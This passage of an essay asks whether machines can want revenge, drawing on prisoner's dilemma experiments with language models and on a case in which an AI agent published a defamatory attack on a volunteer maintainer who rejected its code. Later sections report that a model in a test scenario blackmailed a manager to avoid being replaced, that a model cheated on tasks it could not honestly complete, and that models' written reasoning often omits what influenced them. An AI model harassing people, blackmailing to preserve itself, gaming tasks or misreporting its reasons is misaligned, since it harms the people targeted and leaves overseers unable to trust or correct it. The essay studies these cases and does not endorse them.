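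Tit for tat is easier to exploit because it cooperates again as soon as the other player does. A player who defects once and then cooperates gains 2 points and loses 3 in the next round, if there is one. This is unprofitable only when 3*w* is at least 2, which means the chance of another round must be at least two thirds.

If both players know which round is the last, the threat of punishment stops working, at least between players who reason strictly. Nobody can be punished after the last round, so both defect in it. Since they will defect then whatever happens in the round before, they have no reason to cooperate in that round either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they defect from the start. Game theorists call this backward induction.

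### Revenge as a deterrent

Human revenge may have the same function as grim trigger's threat. *Cognitive systems for revenge and forgiveness* (McCullough, Kurzban and Tabak, 2013) argues that people evolved a mental system for revenge because it discouraged others from harming them.

Their theory uses what psychologists call a welfare tradeoff ratio, which measures how much one person values another's welfare compared with their own. If I value your welfare half as much as mine, I'll do up to 2 units of harm to you to gain 1 unit of benefit for myself. Someone who does you serious harm for a small benefit has shown that his ratio toward you is low. Revenge raises the ratio by teaching him that harming you brings harm to him, even though it doesn't make him like you more. For this to work, he has to connect the retaliation with what he did and expect you to retaliate again if he repeats it.

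The theory also explains why an audience matters. McCullough and colleagues cite research in which a third person's presence doubled the likelihood that a street argument between two men would turn violent. Bystanders who see a man retaliate have a reason not to wrong him themselves. However, not every study finds this effect.

Someone could argue that tit for tat does have a motive for revenge, because it makes exploitation unprofitable just as human revenge does, and that it would be prejudice to grant the motive only to a mechanism made of neurons. Payne and Alloui-Cros even subjected their programs to a kind of natural selection, in which rules that scored well got more copies in the next phase. In one tournament, grim trigger went from two copies to five.

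This argument is mistaken because a motive's function can differ from its content. People probably like sweet things because sugar gave their ancestors energy, but a child who wants cake isn't seeking energy and will still want it when she is full. Similarly, revenge can exist because it deters, even if the avenger never thinks about deterrence and just wants the man who hurt her to suffer. Anscombe would call this motive backward-looking.

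McCullough and colleagues draw much the same distinction. They quote Jon Elster's definition of revenge as an attempt, at some cost or risk to oneself, to make people suffer because they have made one suffer. Their only criticism is that it doesn't explain why anyone would want to do this. They also count some behaviour as revenge when the motive is present but doesn't serve its function of deterrence, as in aggression towards a bad driver one will never meet again.

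Their definition includes function, so harming a provoker counts as revenge only if it comes from a system that selection designed to deter. If "designed" is read generously, many programs meet this definition. But they would meet it regardless of what was happening inside them, so meeting it would not show whether a robot that hits the man who shot it has a motive for retaliation.

Brain research also supports this view. *An Eye for an Eye* reviews findings that associate retaliation with activity in the ventral striatum, a part of the brain involved in anticipating reward. People may therefore find punishment itself rewarding, whether or not any cheat reforms, even though the review suggests that retaliation evolved because it deters cheats.

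### Stolen food and hidden punishment

Experimenters can separate the motive for punishment from its function by making the punishment achieve nothing. An earlier step is to show that the punisher is responding to what somebody did and not just to a loss. Jensen, Call and Tomasello tested this with captive chimpanzees in *Chimpanzees are vengeful but not spiteful* (2007). The animals sat in two facing cages about three feet apart, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In some ways, chimps found to behave better than humans*. A chimpanzee could pull a rope to collapse a table, dropping the food on it to the floor, where neither animal could reach it.

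Kenneally's *Simian crime and punishment* reports that the chimpanzees pulled the rope about 30 per cent of the time when the food was merely out of reach, whether or not another chimpanzee was eating it. When the other chimpanzee had stolen the food by sliding the table away, they pulled the rope 50 per cent of the time, according to Live Science's *The Bright Side of Spite Revealed*. They almost never pulled it while they were eating the food themselves. Jensen described the robbed animals as "exploding black balls of rage".

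The 30 per cent suggests that much of the rope-pulling came from frustration, or something else that didn't depend on a thief. Only the increase after a theft looks like retaliation. The experiment doesn't rule out deterrence, since a thief who loses the food might be less inclined to steal again. But according to *Human and nonhuman norms*, researchers have not managed to get chimpanzees to collapse the tray when the thief had robbed someone else.

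McCullough and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment with people, by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, in which members of a group could put money into a shared pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool and divided it equally, so the group did best if everybody contributed, but each member did best by contributing nothing and taking a share. Players could pay to reduce the earnings of someone who had contributed too little. They did so even though the groups changed after every round, so a punisher could not hope to benefit from the offender's better behaviour later.

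But the offender knew about the punishment and might treat the next group better, so the punisher could have been trying to reform him for other people's benefit. In *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014) removed this possibility by letting people pay for punishment that the offender would never find out about. Both victims and uninvolved observers often chose it, even though it could not teach him anything. This is about as close as an experiment can get to showing a motive to punish someone only for what he has already done.

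### The last-round test

A matching test for a machine would have an announced last round, no audience, and a form of retaliation that lowers the machine's own score. The prisoner's dilemma doesn't meet the last condition. Defecting in the last round gets a program 5 points instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. A program that only maximized its own score would therefore defect too, so when a betrayed program defects in that round, we can't tell whether it is taking revenge.

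The test therefore needs one more choice after the last round. Suppose the program can give up, for example, 1 of its own points to take 3 from the other player, who will never learn why their total is lower. A program whose only goal is points should always refuse, and so should one that punishes only to deter, because there is no one left to deter. A program with a motive for revenge might make the trade, but only against a player who had wronged it.

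To check this, the experimenter would run the same ending with a partner who had always cooperated, and with one whose defection came from a random error the program knew about. If the program pays equally often in all three cases, it is merely destructive. Before choosing, the program should also have to state correctly that no rounds remain and that paying will leave it worse off, because people and programs can misread instructions.

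Even tit for tat could pass the test with one extra line of code. As with the cart and its bump switch, a pass therefore counts only if the program refrains from punishing in other situations where doing so would lower its own score too much.

### How language models respond to a defection

Language models, which produce the answers in chatbots such as ChatGPT, are programs of that kind. They learn from enormous amounts of human writing to predict how a text continues. Researchers can describe the game to one, list the moves so far, and ask for the next move.

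The best-known result is in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), which Akata, Schulz and colleagues published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025 after adding human players. They told GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, that it would play ten rounds. Its opponent defected once and cooperated in every other round, but after the single defection, GPT-4 never cooperated again. When they told it that the other player could make mistakes, it resumed cooperating from round 3.

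GPT-4's continued defection looks vindictive, but defecting against a partner who keeps cooperating earns the highest possible payoff in every round, so GPT-4 had little reason to stop. Its response to the remark about mistakes is more interesting, because people seeking revenge are also supposed to relent when they learn that the injury was an accident. Tit for tat cannot use that information, since it only copies the other player's previous move.

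Payne and Alloui-Cros told their models the payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0) and the chance that the match would end after each round. In seven tournaments against classic rules and one another, the models made nearly 32,000 decisions and wrote a short reason for each. When the match had a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated 15.5 per cent of the time right after the other player had exploited it, compared with 3.4 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a tournament with fewer of the classic rules, these rates rose to 47.3 and 9.1 per cent, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku had the highest rate, 62.6 per cent.

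When a match had a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round, another round was too unlikely for even permanent punishment to keep a partner cooperating. Gemini then cooperated in only 2.2 per cent of its moves. It defected even against players who had just cooperated, so this was not retaliation. GPT-4o mini never defected first. But on the six occasions when another player exploited it and the match continued, it defected in return five times, even though the match would probably end before this could influence the other player.

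Those five moves are the closest the study comes to showing retaliation for its own sake, but they are weak evidence of it. Six occasions are too few to show much, the researchers ran each condition only once, and defecting also protected the model from scoring zero again. McCullough and colleagues note the same ambiguity in people, whose defections in these games may be revenge or may only prevent a further loss.

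The models' written reasons suggest that they usually based their moves on what they expected to happen next. In one that Payne and Alloui-Cros quote, Gemini wrote that its opponent had defected twice and would probably defect again, so it chose to "prioritize maximizing my points in the short term". It used the past defections as evidence about the next move, not as an injury to repay. The prompt had also told the models to maximise their score, so a model that retaliated profitably was following its instructions.

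### What happens when the model knows the last round

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt gave the number of rounds. The table shows how often three of the models cooperated.

| Model | After the other player cooperated | After the other player defected | In round ten |
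|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | under 2.7% |

Affonso calls Claude Opus 4.6 a strict reciprocator and the Gemini 3 models grudge-holders that resemble grim trigger. The figures don't support the second label, because tit for tat also never cooperates immediately after a defection, yet it resumes cooperating once the other player does. Grim trigger keeps defecting even then, and these percentages don't isolate that case. The gap between 4.5 and 2.8 per cent is also small, and the leading models played only one trial in each condition.

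Differences in model and method may explain why Claude's low rate seems to contradict its forgiveness in the earlier tournaments. Those tournaments used an older and smaller Claude model, and Payne and Alloui-Cros counted only defections against a player who had cooperated, while Affonso counted all defections. Neither behaviour is a fixed trait of a company's models. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent in GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent over several versions of Google's models.

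The last-round figures are the most useful because nobody can punish a player for defecting in that round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its moves up to round nine, then defected every time in round ten. This is how a player behaves if its cooperation depends on what the other player might do next. A player that wanted revenge would have defected only against those who had betrayed it. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated more than half the time in the last round. Affonso thinks this model may value cooperation for its own sake, but he allows that it may simply not have applied backward induction.

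A model that can cooperate when it has nothing to gain can perhaps also retaliate under the same condition. Affonso's last-round rates do not show whether this happens, because they combine results against opponents who had defected and opponents who had not, and defecting was profitable against both. One of his other games, about punishing someone for mistreating a third party, comes closer to testing this, although the player in it has not been harmed itself.

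Other studies did not tell the models which round would be the last. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), cooperation stayed between 89 and 95 per cent through all fifteen rounds, but the paper notes that cooperating can be rational for a player who thinks the game may go on. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) had models play a hundred rounds, but the prompt mentioned only "many rounds". It also called the moves blue and yellow so that the models would be less likely to recognise the game.

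Akata and colleagues used a known last round, as did Affonso, but nobody used one in a prisoner's dilemma where punishing lost the model points and gained it nothing.

### Whether human writing explains the pattern

The human writing used to train a language model includes stories about feuds and forgiveness, and probably descriptions of tit for tat. The model might retaliate because such stories usually continue that way, without having been wronged in any sense that matters to it. This is a version of the view that language models play roles.

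There is some evidence that a grudge might be part of the character a language model plays. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation* (2025) found that suitably calibrated models reproduce the overall pattern of human choices without being told to imitate particular people. In *GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023), two players described as concerned with fairness cooperated nearly 100 per cent of the time, while two described as selfish cooperated less than 10 per cent of the time. If a character's description can change cooperation this much, it might also be able to produce a grudge.

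Payne and Alloui-Cros reply that the models cannot simply have remembered the answers, because the matches ended unpredictably and no published tournament had included these opponents. This is a good argument against rote recall, but a weaker one against the idea that the models learned from human writing, in general terms, how people treat cheats, because they could apply that lesson to new opponents.

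Human writing explains the differences between models less well. Affonso reports that people usually cooperate 10 to 20 per cent of the time in a known last round, well above Gemini 3 Pro and well below Claude Opus 4.6. *Nicer Than Humans*, an older study (2024), found three models more cooperative than people. Companies train their models on much the same kind of text, so Affonso attributes the differences mainly to the later training each company uses to shape its model's behaviour, though his data can't prove it.

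Neither explanation rules out a motive, since people also learn from others when to take offence. But both predict retaliation even in a model that has no grievance, so retaliation alone doesn't show that a model has one. Examining the model's internals would help. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) followed a reasoning model through thirty-round games and estimated, after each sentence of its reasoning, how likely the model thought its opponent was to always cooperate and how likely the model itself was to defect. Researchers could use a similar method to look for an internal record of having been wronged, then test whether removing that record changes the model's choice in the last round.

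### The six questions

*Is the damage bad for the machine, and done by someone?* Tit for tat does not use the payoffs. If we changed them so that "defect" gave the other player 5 points, it would still copy each defection, giving 5 points in return. A language model can work out that the other player's choice made it lose 3 points. But it seeks points because the prompt tells it to, so it is doubtful that losing them is bad for it.

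*Does it keep a record of who did it?* Tit for tat needs to remember only its opponent's last move. The language models in the tournaments run by Payne and Alloui-Cros received a longer history with each prompt, up to twenty moves, and their play depended on it. They carried nothing over to the next match.

Both programs aim their response at the player who defected, but a two-player game offers no other target. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* also included games in which the opponent kept changing, so a model could punish the next player for the previous one's defection.

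Tit for tat has no other way to retaliate if it cannot defect. Language models may have one, if the game allows it. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), models that could pass on gossip wrote mostly negative messages about a greedy player, which could harm that player by damaging its reputation. But the game already included gossip, so the models did not have to think of it.

*Does it respond when it has nothing to gain later?* Tit for tat punishes a defection in the last round as it does in any other, because it has no information about which round is last. For language models, the question remains open until someone tests whether they punish when doing so only loses them points.

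Assuming that tit for tat wants revenge doesn't help us predict its moves any better, and it leads us to expect, wrongly, that the program will let an honest mistake pass. GPT-4 did let one pass when told that mistakes were possible, as someone seeking revenge might. But a model that had only learned from human writing how people treat accidents would do the same.

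## The software agent that attacked the man who rejected its code

The language models in those tournaments could retaliate only by choosing "defect". MJ Rathbun, a software agent built on language models, had internet access, a blog and an account on GitHub, a website where programmers share and discuss code. In February 2026 a volunteer rejected a change the agent had offered to a popular piece of software, and within hours the agent published an attack on his character.

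### The rejection and the attack

The software was matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. People download it about 130 million times a month. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain it, had found that a small change might make it slightly faster, and he wrote this up as a task for beginners. Willison (2026), who blogged about the case that week, notes that the task carried the label "Good first issue".

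Rathbun replaced one way of joining columns of numbers with another in three places, and reported that the operation now took 13.18 microseconds instead of 20.63, or 36 per cent less time. Shambaugh closed the request to add this code because he had reserved the task for people. He writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he had spent longer describing the task than it would have taken him to do it, because he wanted a newcomer to learn from it. The maintainers later decided that the speedup depended too much on the machine, so they would not have accepted the code from anyone.

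Rathbun looked up Shambaugh's past work and found that he had made similar improvements, including one that saved 25 per cent. It then wrote an attack of about 1,100 words, titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", and posted a link to it under the closed request. Rathbun accused Shambaugh of prejudice and hypocrisy, and claimed that he felt threatened by AI and was protecting "his little fiefdom". According to Shambaugh, Rathbun also presented invented details as fact and used personal information from elsewhere on the internet. The AI Incident Database (2026), a public collection of reports about AI systems causing harm, has a copy of Shambaugh's first account, which quotes the attack at length.

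Rathbun's second post, *Two Hours of War* (2026), has a section headed "Counterattack", a list of the commands used to "research the target", and the lesson "Fight back". Rathbun soon apologised in the GitHub discussion and on its blog, but left the first attack online. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side.

In mid-February the person who ran Rathbun came forward anonymously and called it a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. In a statement that the AI Incident Database also reproduces, the operator denies having asked for the attack or read it before it appeared. When Rathbun reported a comment from another programmer, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack drew complaints, the operator told Rathbun to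 act more professionally. Nobody has verified this account. The operator let the agent run for another six days after the attack without explaining why.

### An agent whose memory is a set of files

Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software that turns a language model into an agent. A language model remembers nothing from one session to the next, so the software has to supply whatever the model needs, in a cycle that runs roughly like this:

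1. A timer or a new message starts a session. The software puts the agent's personality file, its notes from earlier sessions and the current task into one text.
2. The model continues the text with a command, such as one that fetches new comments from GitHub.
3. The software runs the command and adds the result to the text.
4. The model reads the longer text and writes the next command. If it will need something in a later session, it has to save it in a file.

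The operator had told Rathbun to set its own timers for finding projects, offering changes and answering comments. The operator also wanted to follow this work without getting messages, and so had told Rathbun to blog about it often. Blogging about the rejection was therefore routine, and only the post's content was unusual.

The personality file, SOUL.md, described Rathbun as important and as a "scientific programming God". It included the instruction "Don't stand down" and told Rathbun not to let people or other AIs bully it and to push back when necessary. It also encouraged Rathbun to have strong opinions and point out problems. But the file recommended charm over cruelty, and "The Only Real Rule" was "Don't be an asshole."

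Rathbun could edit this file, and the operator doesn't know when the line about not standing down first appeared. Spelling mistakes in other lines suggest that a person typed them. So the file may combine the operator's description of a character with the agent's own additions.

The operator also switched between models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything the agent did. Nobody has said which model wrote the attack, or whether the same one wrote the apology. If Rathbun had a grudge that could last between sessions, it must have been in the files, because the model carried nothing over and might have been replaced by another.

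### Five explanations

The operator may have ordered the attack or written it. Shambaugh thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that Rathbun acted without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator ordered or approved the post, and a 5 per cent chance that a person was only pretending to be an agent. These figures are guesses, though well-informed ones. A reconstruction on his blog, The Shamblog, shows that Rathbun was active day and night for 59 hours, with the attack 8 hours in. A person could hardly have typed all of that, but the operator could have sent the agent one short instruction, and admits to sending short messages. Shambaugh also notes that the blog posts and the operator's statement differ in style, even in the shape of the apostrophes. This helps show who wrote the posts, but the operator could still have had the idea. Stronger evidence that the operator didn't order the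 attack is that Rathbun apologised and attacked nobody else, since someone who had ordered it for fun would probably have wanted more.

The personality file could have produced the attack without any such order. An agent told to have strong opinions and not to back down might well write a combative post when somebody rejects its work. Shambaugh finds the file strikingly tame. It contains none of the elaborate tricks people use to get round a model's safety training, and no instruction to harm anyone. However, the file alone can't explain why Rathbun attacked Shambaugh's character instead of defending its code, especially as its one "real rule" discouraged this.

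A third possibility is that the model continued a familiar kind of story. In many online posts, someone describes a rejection, blames it on prejudice and names the person responsible. Rathbun's post follows this pattern closely, even using the stock phrase "Let that sink in." This explanation also accounts for the invented details and for the confident claims about Shambaugh's insecurity, for which Rathbun had no evidence. The model would have added them because a story of this kind needs a villain with a motive.

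Rathbun may instead have been pressing for its code to be accepted. Shambaugh describes the post as an attempt to shame him into accepting the change, and the link under the closed request fits this, since the other maintainers would see it there. In its second post, Rathbun listed what it might do next: watch for Shambaugh's response, appeal to the other maintainers, keep contributing, and document future incidents to build a case for the rights of AI contributors. But insulting a maintainer is a poor way to get his approval, and Rathbun also valued the attack as a permanent record of bad behaviour, which would do little to get one change accepted.

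The fifth explanation is retaliation, and many people assumed it. Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* calls the post "retribution". If the rejection counts as a harm to Rathbun, the post was retaliation, but it is harder to show that it was revenge. Rathbun's use of "counterattack" and "fight back" suggests revenge, but people also fight back to get their way.

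An engineer with the original files and models could separate these explanations by running the scene again with one thing changed.

| Explanation | What to change | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| The operator ordered it | Block all messages from the operator | No attack |
| The personality file produced it | Delete "Don't stand down" and similar lines | A milder reply |
| The model continued a familiar story | Give a dull technical reason for the rejection | No accusation of prejudice |
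| It was pressing for acceptance | Announce that nobody's version of the change will ever be accepted | No attack |
| It wanted revenge | Make the same announcement | An attack, but not if Rathbun learns that Shambaugh never closed the request |

Each version would need many runs, because a language model's choice of words is partly random. Nobody has published such an experiment, and it would be hard to do properly because the operator is anonymous and the several models involved are unnamed. The results might also support more than one explanation. The file could have led the model to play a proud programmer, and stories about such programmers could have supplied both the wish to get the code accepted and the wish to get even.

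### The role and the actor

In "Role play with large language models" (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued that we should think of a chatbot as playing a character. Training on human writing lets a model continue a text in the voice of almost anyone. Later training and the text the model receives narrow the choice of character, but not necessarily to one.

They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. The model says it has thought of an object and answers questions about it. If the player gives up, the model names an object that fits all its answers. But if the player regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object that fits equally well. Unlike a person who plays honestly, the model doesn't choose an object at the start, and its final reply only has to fit the answers already in the text.

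This is a useful way to think about Rathbun. SOUL.md resembles an actor's notes about a part, and we might expect a proud, combative programmer to lash out when their work is rejected. Suppose we could run the model a hundred times from the moment just after the rejection, and it attacked Shambaugh in thirty runs, thanked him in fifty and moved on to another project in the rest. (These figures are invented.) It would then be misleading to say that it wanted revenge before it began to write. If it attacked him in nearly every run, even when we reworded the rejection, there would be a better case that it had a motive beforehand.

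Shambaugh had already answered the objection that agents like Rathbun are only computers playing characters, calling it "true but irrelevant". He wrote that when a man breaks into your house, it makes no difference whether he is a career criminal or just trying out that life.

This is surely right about the harm. The accusations were public and used Shambaugh's real name, so an employer who searched for him would find them whether a person or a program had written them. Shanahan and his co-authors agree that an agent playing a character with a survival instinct could do as much harm as a person who really had that instinct.

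But the burglar comparison doesn't settle whether Rathbun had a motive, because both burglars have one. The first wants money and the second perhaps wants excitement. An actor playing Iago, who destroys Othello out of spite, need not feel any spite towards the actor playing Othello, and may be speaking the lines because he is paid. On the role-play account, Rathbun's anger may have been like Iago's, with no one behind it who was angry with Shambaugh.

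The comparison with an actor has a weakness too. An actor has wants of his own outside the play and can drop the role in an emergency. It is unclear what, if anything, Rathbun wanted outside its role. If it wanted nothing else, we can't explain away the character's motive by pointing to the actor's real one. Rathbun's commands also had real effects, unlike violence on stage. A system that keeps track of who rejected its code, acts against him because of it, and would stop if it learned it had the wrong man meets much of what Davidson and Anscombe require, even if it learned to behave that way from stories. The role-play account is most convincing as a reason to doubt that these states last, because a character that exists only while the model is writing it can turn from fury to apology as soon as the text calls for something else.

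### What the agent's own reasons are worth

Unlike the machines discussed earlier, Rathbun gave reasons for what it did. It wrote that people should judge code by its quality, that Shambaugh was protecting his ego, and that nobody should accept discrimination quietly. If a person wrote this, we would take it as fairly good evidence of his motive, though he might be making his motive sound better than it was.

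Experiments give us less confidence in a model's stated reasons, because they can leave out something that changed its answer. In "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's choice, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. The reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's own model, did so about 25 per cent of the time, and that of DeepSeek's R1 about 39 per cent.

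Another Anthropic study, Jack Lindsey's "Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models" (2025), tested whether a model could identify what it had intended to write. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into a model's answer and asked the model about it. The model usually called the word a mistake. But when he also inserted the internal pattern for that word into the model's earlier activity, the model was more likely to accept the word as its own and make up a reason for it. Its response therefore depended on its earlier internal activity and not just on whether the word fitted, but this also meant that Lindsey could make it claim an intention he had planted.

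*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the case of an angry agent. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 programming tasks that it could not honestly complete, such as adding up a long list of numbers impossibly fast. On that task it normally cheated in 30 per cent of runs. When they strengthened a pattern inside the model associated with desperation, it cheated every time. Yet in the example they describe, its reasoning remained calm and methodical, so someone who read only that reasoning would have missed what had made it more likely to cheat.

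These findings don't show that Rathbun's reasons were false. They concern other models and tasks, and in some runs the models did mention what had influenced them. But Rathbun has a poor record of describing itself accurately. In a later comment quoted on The Shamblog, it claimed to have deployed itself and to have given itself the advice not to waste effort on arguments. In another post, it wrote that it had written its own personality file, or that maybe somebody had written it on its behalf.

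The agent's reasons may matter more for what it does next. Its files are its memory, so a reason it writes down in one session can become part of the text it acts on in the next. If Rathbun saved "Fight back" in its notes, that sentence could help cause a second attack even if it had nothing to do with the first. A person can talk himself into a grudge in a similar way. An investigator who had the files could delete the sentence and see whether the agent still attacked.

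### Looking for anger inside a model

The experiment on desperation was part of a larger study of whether language models have anything inside them that works like an emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues started with 171 words for emotions. For each one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who felt it, twelve on each of 100 topics. The researchers then ran the stories through the model and recorded the activity of its artificial neurons, which one can write as a long list of numbers. To find what was distinctive about anger, they took a difference:

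pattern for anger = average activity for stories about anger − average activity for stories about all the emotions

They also removed from the patterns anything prominent in emotionally neutral text. Then they checked the patterns on text the model had not written for the study. Each pattern was most active on passages that expressed its emotion or described something likely to provoke it.

The anger pattern could become active without the researchers interfering. One user asked for help getting young, low-income people to spend more on a mobile game with chance-based features. The pattern stayed active while the model listed the harms this would do, and weakened around the time the model refused.

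Finding a pattern doesn't show that it affects what the model does, so the researchers also altered it while the model was running:

new activity = normal activity + strength × typical size of the activity × pattern

Here the pattern has a length of one, so a strength of 0.05 adds the pattern at one-twentieth the usual size of the activity. A negative strength suppresses the pattern.

They used this method in a scenario where the model plays Alex, an email assistant at an invented company. Alex learns from the company's emails that it will soon be replaced and that Kyle, the manager in charge of the replacement, is having an affair. Without interference, the model blackmailed Kyle in 22 per cent of runs. Applying desperation at a strength of 0.05 raised this to 72 per cent, and applying calm at the same strength lowered it to zero.

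Anger made blackmail more common up to a strength of about 0.025, but beyond that the rate fell. At 0.1, the model wrote "Let him BURN" and told the whole company about the affair instead of using it to bargain.

The researchers showed that a state resembling anger can change a model's behaviour, at least when they strengthen it artificially. The change is relevant to revenge because the model exposed the affair instead of using it for blackmail. A blackmail threat works only while the secret is kept, so the model harmed Kyle but gave up its only means of stopping him.

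But this doesn't establish revenge. Sofroniew and colleagues think that extreme anger disrupted the model's planning. If so, it may have been trying to save itself and doing it badly. The model also often exposed Kyle when they strongly suppressed calm, so the response was not peculiar to anger. Kyle also hadn't replaced Alex yet. In a better test, the researchers would tell the model that the replacement had already happened and could not be reversed, then give it the chance to expose him, much like the costly choice after the last round of a prisoner's dilemma. They would also need a version in which somebody else had ordered the replacement.

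The researchers extracted the pattern from stories about angry characters, so strengthening it may just make the model more likely to write what an angry character would do. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) makes this objection, arguing that a model can represent fear or anger as belonging to a user or a fictional person, and that this representation can influence the text because the model uses it for prediction. To show that the emotion belonged to the agent, researchers would have to find a state that depended on the system's own history and circumstances, and that the emotional concepts in its training data did not fully explain. For Rathbun, this might be a state that returned whenever Shambaugh's name came up, and that was absent in a copy of the agent whose code he had accepted.

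*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) compares Anthropic's findings with what emotions do in animals, and finds only partial support for the claim that Claude has "functional emotions". In people, the brain activity that goes with an emotion varies widely from one occasion to another, whereas Claude's patterns are consistent. Emotions in animals also change attention, motivation and the speed of decisions as a situation develops, and the paper finds no such reorganisation in Claude. An angry person has trouble thinking about anything else, but nobody has shown that an anger pattern in Claude has a comparable effect.

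Anthropic's researchers use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of behaviour that are modelled on people's emotional behaviour and driven by these internal representations. They say their results do not show that the model feels anything. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the representations as mostly "local", meaning that they track the emotion relevant to the text at that point rather than a lasting mood. If Claude writes a story, they may follow a character's emotions and then return to Claude's own when the story ends. The model can still look back at earlier parts of the conversation, so an early slight could affect what it writes much later. To carry a slight from one session to the next, an agent like Rathbun would need a written record.

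We can't tell from the study whether an anger pattern was active when Rathbun wrote its post. Nobody has said whether the operator's models included Sonnet 4.5, and the blackmail experiments used an early version of it. The released version showed too much awareness of being tested to blackmail anyone in this scenario. Still, Anthropic has a fair point against a complete ban on anthropomorphism. If "angry" names a pattern that can be measured, and altering that pattern changes what the model does, the word describes more than how the model looks to us. It would pass Dennett's test of adding a prediction, but it wouldn't answer Searle's question about feeling.

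### A vacuum cleaner that could not recharge

Rathbun had no body to damage, but language models have also been tested in robots. In *Butter-Bench* (2025), Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in practical jobs, had language models control a robot vacuum cleaner and run errands around an office, such as delivering butter. In one run with Claude Sonnet 3.5, the robot's battery was low and it could not dock with its charger.

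The model's log turned into pages of comic despair, including diagnoses of its own psychological problems, a declaration that the system had achieved consciousness and chosen chaos, and a line from HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Other models facing a low battery were much calmer, which is a reason not to treat the outburst as what running out of power is like for a machine. The jokes and the HAL line suggest that it came from films and internet humour.

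Spot, the police robot, would have dealt with the same problem by warning its operator and sitting down. Someone who watched only the vacuum cleaner's movements would have seen a robot trying and failing to dock, and could have explained them without mentioning panic. The log makes the scene more moving, but the dead battery is no worse for the robot because of it.

Language could make a practical difference, however, if a person caused the trouble. If a man unplugged the charger in view of the robot's camera, Spot would record at most a battery fault code. A robot controlled by a language model could write in its log that the man in the green jacket had unplugged its charger. Because the model reads that log before choosing its next action, the robot could then follow him to ask him to plug it back in, report him, or block his way.

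This would also answer part of an earlier worry about talking robots, that the software that composes their sentences might have no connection to the software that moves their limbs. In an agent of this kind, the same model composes the sentences and makes at least the large decisions about movement. The model still might not correctly report why it chose to follow the man. Separate software usually handles balance and obstacles, so if the robot bumped his ankle on the way, the log might contain a reason for following him but none for bumping him.

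### The six questions

*Is the damage bad for the machine, and done by someone?* Rathbun certainly blamed someone for the rejection and described it as an injustice. The rejection was less clearly bad for Rathbun. The operator had given it the job of getting changes accepted, and it said its mission was to "bootstrap my existence by creating value through code", but it didn't need this one change to be accepted in order to keep running.

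The agent kept a more detailed record of who rejected its code than any of the earlier machines kept of who damaged them. It had Shambaugh's name, his reason for closing the request and a history of his work, and it published them.

*Is the response aimed at whoever did it?* The attack named Shambaugh and discussed his motives and his past. But he was applying matplotlib's policy, so a complaint about the policy should have gone to the whole team. People who want revenge on an institution also often target the person who dealt with them.

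*Does it find other means when the first is blocked?* When Shambaugh closed its request, Rathbun turned from programming to publicity. It also got round a smaller obstacle, a wrong link in its comment, by deleting the comment and posting a corrected one. It had an appeal to the other maintainers as a fallback.

*Does it respond when nothing is to be gained later?* We can't tell from the attack, since Rathbun was still trying to change somebody's mind. Its later behaviour counts slightly against revenge, because it apologised and went back to offering code to other projects even though Shambaugh had not given way. But the apology may be no better as evidence of remorse than the attack was of hatred, because the operator had told Rathbun in the meantime to be more professional.

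For a few hours, "it wants revenge" predicted Rathbun's behavior better than the description of its design did. Someone who knew only that Rathbun was a language model with a timer, some files and a job fixing bugs would hardly have expected it to research a volunteer's past, but someone who thought it wanted revenge might have. That second person would also have expected it to keep pursuing him after the first attack failed to change his mind. "It wants its code accepted and won't back down" predicts the research and the public pressure about as well, and fits the list of next steps better. Neither motive predicts the apology without the operator's message.

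## HAL 9000 and whether a machine's motive could be held against it

Rathbun's motive remains a guess because nobody has published the files that might reveal it. In fiction, the author can tell us a character's motive. HAL 9000 is the computer that runs the spaceship in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the 1968 film by Stanley Kubrick and the novel by Arthur C. Clarke. HAL can talk and play chess. It kills members of the crew, and Clarke gives its reasons in the novel.

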